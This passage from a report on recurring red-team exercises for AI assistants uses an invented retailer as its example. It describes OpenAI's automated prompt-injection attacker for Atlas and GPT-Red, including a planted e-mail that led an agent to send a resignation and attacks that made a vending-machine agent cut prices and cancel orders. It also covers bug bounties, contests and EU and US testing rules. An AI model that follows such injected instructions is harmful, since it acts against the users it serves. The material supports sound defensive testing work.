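The most doubtful assumption is that every exercise has the same independent chance of finding a given weakness. Some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. If half have a detection chance of 90% and half have 30%, the average chance is still 60%. With quarterly exercises, the easy ones last 69 days on average and the hard ones 269, so the overall average is 169 days, compared with 119 if every weakness had a 60% chance.

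The assumption also makes frequent automated tests look better than they are. A weekly attack with a detection chance of only 20% seems to bring the average down to 46 days, far better than the quarterly exercise. But an AI attacker with no access to the gift message will never find a weakness there, however often it runs. For that weakness d is zero, and only a tester who looks somewhere new can find it.

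The retailer can roughly estimate d by planting known weaknesses in the test copy without telling the red team. If the team finds six out of ten, 60% is a fair first guess. But ten is a small sample, and the planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones.

### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

With Atlas, OpenAI tried to shorten both the wait for a test and the time to repair. Its agent could read pages, click and type in the user's browser, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI described its method for finding and repairing prompt injections on December 22, 2025:

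1. A language model plays the attacker. It has a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an e-mail or transfer money, and proposes an injection that might achieve it.
2. A simulator works out how the Atlas agent would react to the injection and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection. It repeats the simulation several times before committing to a final version.
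4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for successful attacks, so it gets better with practice.
5. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently work.
6. Engineers study the attack records for faults outside the model, for instance in monitoring or in the safety instructions.

OpenAI can also feed in techniques it sees real attackers using. Its own attacker has an advantage over real attackers because it can read the agent's private reasoning and see why an injection failed. The retailer's engineer gave the human red team similar help by reading the logs after each draft.

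In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted e-mail and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says the attacker can direct harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attackers produced only a particular phrase or a single unwanted action.

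After the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. The announcement doesn't give success rates from before and after, so outsiders can't judge how much this helped. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six months later, researchers at the security company LayerX got Atlas and several rival browsers to bypass their guardrails. Whether the December work had missed this attack or LayerX had thought of something new, the result is a reason to keep testing.

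By July 2026 the attacker had become GPT-Red, which OpenAI now trains alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and still finish the user's task. Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an e-mail or a banner on a web page, and what counts as success. An objective-based exercise likewise defines the attacker's starting access and intended outcome, so the training amounts to running such exercises repeatedly without human attackers.

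OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The success rate of the fake-reasoning attacks fell below 10%. OpenAI also checked that the model had kept its abilities and hadn't simply learned to refuse more requests. These are large improvements, but the 0.05% failure rate is against the same attacker that helped train the model, and a different attacker may do better.

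Training on more attacks does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which such training made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may contain the same attack many times. OpenAI's training method should reduce this risk, because once the defenders can resist an attack, GPT-Red gets no reward for repeating it and has to find another.

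OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* announced that the short-lived Atlas browser would stop working on August 9, 2026, and that its agent features would move into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026), the new desktop app can log in to accounts, download files and store passwords, and a separate browser on OpenAI's servers lets agents work remotely. The lessons about injection should carry over, but the Atlas results are of little use for assessing a stored password or a download folder that Atlas's testers never had access to.

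The retailer can copy only part of this loop. It rents its model and can't retrain it, but it can run an AI attacker every week and use the successful attacks to improve its tools and permissions. When its supplier retrains the model, the retailer gets an update that it has to test like any other change.

### Rewards for outsiders and recurring contests

Some companies pay outsiders who report weaknesses, so they can learn of problems between scheduled exercises. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts reports at any time and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Participants must get past the company's filters and obtain detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Anthropic sets this goal and lets participants choose the method, so the program works as an objective-based exercise with no end date. Participants apply through HackerOne and sign a confidentiality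 agreement. They may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so other companies can't easily learn from it.

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks an agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The e-mail attack that extracted an order record from the retailer worked 62% of the time, so a similar attack on an OpenAI agent would meet that threshold. The rule means OpenAI's staff don't have to investigate flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that an attacker could repeat until one worked. The public programme doesn't cover ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes on jailbreaks for specific harms, such as help with biological weapons.

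The retailer could open its test copy to approved outsiders and pay anyone who obtains the marker word from a made-up customer's order. It would need staff to answer reports, many of which would probably be poor. It also couldn't treat a month without reports as evidence that the system is secure, because participants choose whether to look. A hired team with a fixed budget at least guarantees a certain amount of effort.

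Public contests draw more people for a shorter time. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes one that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, in which researchers developed new injections against specific defences. Gray Swan runs contests regularly. Its earlier platform offered new challenges every Wednesday, and participants in one of its competitions broke every model tested.

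Gray Swan relaunched the platform on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2. Participants attack models inside simulated environments that Gray Swan has already tried to break out of. A person must supervise every AI agent used in the contest, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

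The relaunch is partly an attempt to keep enough attackers taking part. The most successful participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The new platform therefore has challenges for beginners, training certificates, and a way for the best participants to join paid tests. If too few people take part, a contest may produce fewer successful attacks even though the models are no safer.

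For the retailer, public contests are mainly a source of new attacks to try on the test copy.

### Testing the live system or a copy

Before launch, the retailer could test only a copy. Now it can also attack the system that its customers use.

| | Live system | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Real defences, current data and staff who don't expect an attack | Only as realistic as its last update |
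| **Possible harm** | Real customers may suffer, or the service may slow down | Little, if the copy is properly isolated |
| **Number of attempts** | A few | Thousands |
| **Best used for** | Confirming a finished attack and checking whether anyone notices | Searching for attacks and testing changes before release |

A team can search for attacks on a copy of the system and then confirm that they work on the live one. OpenAI did this with an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. This is a single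 case, but it shows that attacks developed on a good copy can work on the live system at the first serious attempt.

A copy also gets out of date. By March, the retailer's live assistant may have 40 new help articles and a changed refund rule, while the copy still has the articles and rule from launch. The retailer should rebuild the copy before each full exercise and keep a list of the remaining differences. Anthropic avoids much of this problem in its reward programme by giving participants free access to a version of its most advanced model that has the same filters as the live one.

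The retailer should keep live tests short. The attackers can use two accounts that belong to the retailer's staff, send the finished e-mail a few times, and stop when the marker word arrives. The exercise manager needs to know the exact time, and the model's supplier has to agree. The support staff shouldn't know in advance, because how long they take to notice is one of the few things that can't be tested on a copy.

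### When one exercise is enough

Repeating exercises takes a lot of staff time. The retailer's two exercises took 43 staff days together, so running both every quarter would take 172 days a year, not including repairs or retests. The whole launch programme took 128. OpenAI, which has far more money, also says that human exercises take a long time to design and run.

The retailer might try to reduce the work by alternating objectives, testing order records in one quarter and refunds in the next. This halves the work to 86 days. But each objective is then tested only every 180 days, so the average exposure for an order-record weakness is 224 days, unless the refund team happens to find it. Managers may still believe that they test quarterly, because there is an exercise every quarter. The T in the formula is the time between exercises with the same objective.

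In some situations a one-off exercise is the better choice:

- **The system will not last.** If the retailer runs a gift adviser for six weeks before Christmas and then switches it off, a quarterly repeat would come too late.
- **Somebody has to make a specific decision.** A buyer who is choosing between two suppliers' assistants can give both the same objective and the same budget. The result has to stay valid only until the contract is signed.
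- **Something has gone wrong.** After a leak, the retailer needs to know quickly which route the attacker used and whether the repair has closed it. A narrow exercise of a few days can settle that.

Problems usually arise later, when people keep citing the result. They treat the buyer's comparison as proof that the chosen assistant is safe, although the supplier has since replaced its model. The repair after a leak is also a change, and it could introduce another weakness. The retailer can limit this misuse by putting an expiry rule on the first page of every report, such as "This result lapses on June 30, or earlier if the model, tools, instructions or permissions change." A low-risk system may then need only a regression suite, but a system that handles e-mail from strangers and pays out money needs a date for its next exercise.

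### Keeping repeats from becoming a checklist

Critics can object that regular exercises turn into the checklist testing they were meant to improve on. By the fourth quarter, the same two attackers know the assistant well and start with the e-mails that nearly worked last time, and the engineers have learned what to expect and prepared for it. The number of findings falls, and the managers conclude that the system is getting safer, when in fact the team is working through an unwritten list.

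Microsoft warns against rerunning a fixed set of scenarios indefinitely and wants the security team to keep adding techniques. Adding techniques helps with individual attacks, but a team can add 50 new e-mails every quarter and still never look at the gift message.

The retailer should keep the objective and the proof of success the same, so that it can compare results, but change how the team searches. It could reserve half of each budget for routes that no earlier team has tried. It could also replace one of the two attackers each time. Replacing both would lose their knowledge of the system, and Anthropic considers this kind of knowledge very valuable in its long collaboration with government testers. The retailer should also hide some stored attacks from the developers, so that they can't adjust the assistant to resist those specific attacks. Gray Swan similarly keeps its benchmark items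 private to keep them out of models' training data.

The retailer should review the objective at least once a year. Order records may have been the most attractive target at launch, but a thief might now prefer to redirect parcels with the new address tool. If two exercises in a row produce no new route or step towards the objective, the retailer should move the old attacks into the regression suite, where software can run them at almost no cost, and give the attackers a different objective.

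## What laws, standards and company policies require

The invented retailer probably wouldn't break any AI law by launching the example assistant in the EU or the US without an objective-based exercise. Legal duties to test an AI product by attacking it fall mainly on the developers of the most capable models, and those duties don't specify an objective. Some financial firms in the EU must run objective-based tests repeatedly, but under a law that covers computer systems in general. If the retailer has customers in the EU, it is expected under data protection law to test its security measures regularly, but it can choose the method and the interval.

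### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that they could cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't specify what kind of attacker to simulate, which harmful outcomes or weaknesses to test for, or how often to test.

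According to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, developers should evaluate the model, "in particular" before its first release, and can use internal or independent testers. They should then assess and reduce risks continuously. A developer could argue that one round of adversarial testing before launch, followed by other kinds of monitoring, is enough.

These duties began in August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

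The retailer rents its model, so the duty under Article 55 falls on its supplier. The supplier's tests might show whether the model helps people make weapons, but not whether a stranger can get an order record out of the retailer's lookup tool.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to test them before release against measures chosen in advance. These tests need not involve an attacker. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A shop's support agent would normally belong to neither group.

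### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) to show how they comply with Article 55. Its safety chapter requires a full risk assessment before release. The developer identifies risks, writes a scenario for each, evaluates the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. Every assessment must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

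The Code lists red teaming as only one example method, alongside benchmarks, sets of questions and simulations. But a developer that relies on safeguards must test them under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. It must also draw out as much of the model's capability as the attackers in its scenario could. The assessment must go beyond a fixed list of tests and include open-ended testing. A scenario with a particular attacker resembles an objective, but the Code doesn't require developers to define what would prove success or how many attempts to allow.

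After release, signatories run lighter tests, which can be fully automated, at trigger points they choose. They must repeat the full assessment when something seriously undermines their reasons for accepting a risk, such as new tools, a different use or an incident with a similar model. If the cause is a deliberate change the developer makes to the model, it must finish the reassessment before customers get the new version.

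Developers must also update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if they will replace it with a more capable one within a month, or if it is at least about as safe as a model that already meets the Code's conditions. The exemption for unchanged models is a weakness because attacks can improve while a model stays the same. Developers must still update the report if a new attack technique shows that their earlier assessment was materially wrong, but they have to notice the technique and reach that conclusion themselves.

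The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is similar to or safer than a suitable reference model, or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) reports earlier discussions about dropping this requirement. Evaluators must get enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods, but not as a minimum. In 2026, some outside testers of leading models had three to eight days, though they may not have been the evaluators a developer relied on under the Code.

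Once a model is on the market, developers must give outside evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This deadline makes it harder to suppress an embarrassing report, but it appears only in the rules on testing after release.

### Recurring objective-based tests in finance

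The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the clearest legal model of a recurring objective-based exercise. It requires selected financial firms to run the threat-led tests that central banks developed. According to Springlex's *Article 26 Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes*, which reproduces the law, these firms must test their critical live systems at least every three years, though their regulator can ask them to test more or less often.

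Regulators choose the firms by their impact, importance to financial stability and technology risks, according to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.26*. Very small firms are exempt. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (February 2025) covers the selection criteria, the use of a firm's own testers and each phase of testing from scoping to repairs.

According to the explanatory website *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*, testing lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, attackers and defenders review the results together, and the regulator certifies the test. Firms must complete the first cycle by January 17, 2028.

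FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, explains that threat-led testing under the DORA regulation follows TIBER-EU, whose testers pursue set objectives. The regulation also requires firms to run appropriate tests, such as vulnerability scans, at least once a year on all systems that support critical or important functions. Firms can meet this yearly requirement with a checklist, but those selected for threat-led testing can't use one in place of that test.

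Whether an AI system is in scope depends on what it does. The law refers to the technology behind critical functions and makes no exception for AI. A version of the example assistant that approved payments for a bank would probably be in scope, even if the bank rented the model, because the tests extend to outsourced systems. An assistant that only answered questions about opening hours would probably be out of scope.

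Three years between exercises is long for a product that changes every few weeks. The exposure formula for regular exercises gives an average exposure of about 1,290 days, or three and a half years, with a 60% chance of detection and a repair time of 14 days. The yearly tests should catch some weaknesses earlier, but a scan is unlikely to find an attack chain like the one that exposed the order record.

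### Technical standards

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It covers companies that operate AI systems as well as those that develop them, so a retailer that operates one could adopt it. The standard is voluntary, but a customer could make it a condition of a contract. It requires security testing before release and again after a major update, and recommends independent testers. A company could meet these requirements with a checklist. The standard doesn't set a schedule for regular retesting, so a weakness that the first test missed could remain until the next major update.

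No finished international standard for AI red teaming exists yet. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, lists a red teaming project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, that began in April 2025. In August 2026 its number still included the letters AWI, for "approved work item", which mark an early stage of drafting. Companies can't yet follow it, so a vendor's claim to comply would be overstated.

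In the US, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly while they are in use. Its companion guide for generative AI suggests red teaming for several risks. Both are voluntary, and neither requires testers to pursue a stated outcome. NIST's taxonomy of attacks can help testers write a checklist, but it doesn't require testing either.

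### US law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

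The developers therefore decide much of what testing they must do. They must review the framework every year and publish a report with each new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require a red team exercise or set a date for retesting. A developer that promised little testing would have to do little, although readers could see what it had promised.

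The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, such as the 2026 order on previews of new models. A 2023 executive order defined AI red teaming and required developers of powerful models to report their red-team results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Intervals in developers' own policies

METR compared the safety policies of 12 AI developers in December 2025. Nine covered the timing or frequency of evaluations, while those of Cohere, xAI and Nvidia did not.

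Companies differ in how often they test and in what triggers a new test. Naver, a South Korean company, planned to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since replaced, required a new assessment when a model was built with the equivalent of four times as much computing power, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods. Triggers like these are based on the model's abilities, so a retailer connecting the same model to a new refund tool would not prompt a new test.

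OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets both the California law and the EU Code. It closely follows the Code's schedule, but its wording is looser in several places:

| Subject | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Six-month deadline** | Developers update the report, with three exceptions | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
| **Exception for unchanged models** | The model has not changed | The model has not "materially" changed |
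| **Lighter tests** | Developers conduct them at trigger points | OpenAI "may from time to time" conduct them |
| **Outside evaluators** | Mandatory, with two exceptions | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

The framework is a public summary. OpenAI may have made firmer commitments in the full version it gives to the EU, but the public can't read that version, so it can't hold the company to them. OpenAI reviews the framework at least every 12 months, but this review checks the testing policy and doesn't involve attacking a model again. OpenAI does acknowledge the limits of a one-off test, and treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do.

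### The requirements compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Kind of test | When and how often | Objective or list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Mainly before release; no fixed interval | Neither |
| **Code of Practice** | Developers that sign it | Full risk assessment; red teaming is one method | Before release and after material changes; reports every six months, with exceptions | Neither, but its scenarios resemble objectives |
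| **EU AI Act, high-risk rules** | Providers of high-risk systems | Tests against measures set in advance | Before release; rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Neither |
| **DORA, threat-led tests** | Financial firms chosen by regulators | Imitation of real attackers on live systems | Normally at least every three years | Objective |
| **DORA, routine tests** | Financial firms, with exemptions for the smallest | Scans and other security tests | At least yearly for critical functions | A list is enough |
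| **ETSI EN 304 223** | Organisations that adopt it | Security testing | Before release and after major updates | Neither |
| **ISO/IEC TS 42119-7** | Nobody yet | Red teaming | Not settled | Not settled |
| **NIST's framework** | Nobody; voluntary | Testing and evaluation | Before deployment and regularly in use | Neither |
| **California's law** | Large frontier developers | Whatever their published frameworks describe | Framework reviewed yearly; report with each new model | Neither |
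| **OpenAI's framework** | OpenAI | Evaluations, with red teaming as further evidence | Before deployment; decision on a new report every six months | Neither |

Of the binding rules, only DORA's threat-led testing requirement calls for tests that are both repeated and more than a checklist. A developer that signs the Code can't rely on a checklist alone, but one full assessment may be enough if its model and the risks don't change. Microsoft suggests quarterly tests for high-risk agents, which is more frequent than any of the legal intervals but not mandatory.

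### Arguments about prescribing more

Compulsory exercises would cost money that some companies don't have. The retailer's order-record exercise took 28 staff days before any repairs. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time. This criticism concerns the Act in general, but it would also apply to a rule requiring every shop with a chatbot to run such an exercise.

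Detailed rules also take a long time to write. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, although Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols". In a statement on an EU AI Act website, the Code's chairs favour regular updates, for example every two years. Even that may be too slow for a rule about attack methods. If a law had required testing with AgentDojo's standard attack, GPT-5 Mini would have passed despite its weakness to adaptive attacks.

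Regulators may also lack the staff to check companies' tests. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If companies had to submit thousands of test reports, many would probably go unread, and a cursory test would satisfy the rule as well as a thorough one.

A developer that spends an extra month on testing launches a month later than rivals that don't. A common minimum for testing would remove much of that disadvantage. It would also give outside testers a requirement to cite when a developer offers them three days or refuses access. Developers have an interest in keeping words such as "may" and "appropriate" in the rules, which let them decide how much testing is enough.

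DORA offers a model for more detailed rules that don't specify which attacks to use. Regulators select the firms whose failure would do the most damage, each firm proposes a scope for the regulator to approve, and the testers choose their methods. A similar rule for AI could require a stated attacker and outcome, proof of success, a minimum testing period, and a retest after major changes or by a fixed date. Those requirements would remain useful as attack techniques changed. Regulators could apply the rule to agents that move large sums or control critical services, and let a shop whose agent has a $200 refund limit make its own decision about testing.
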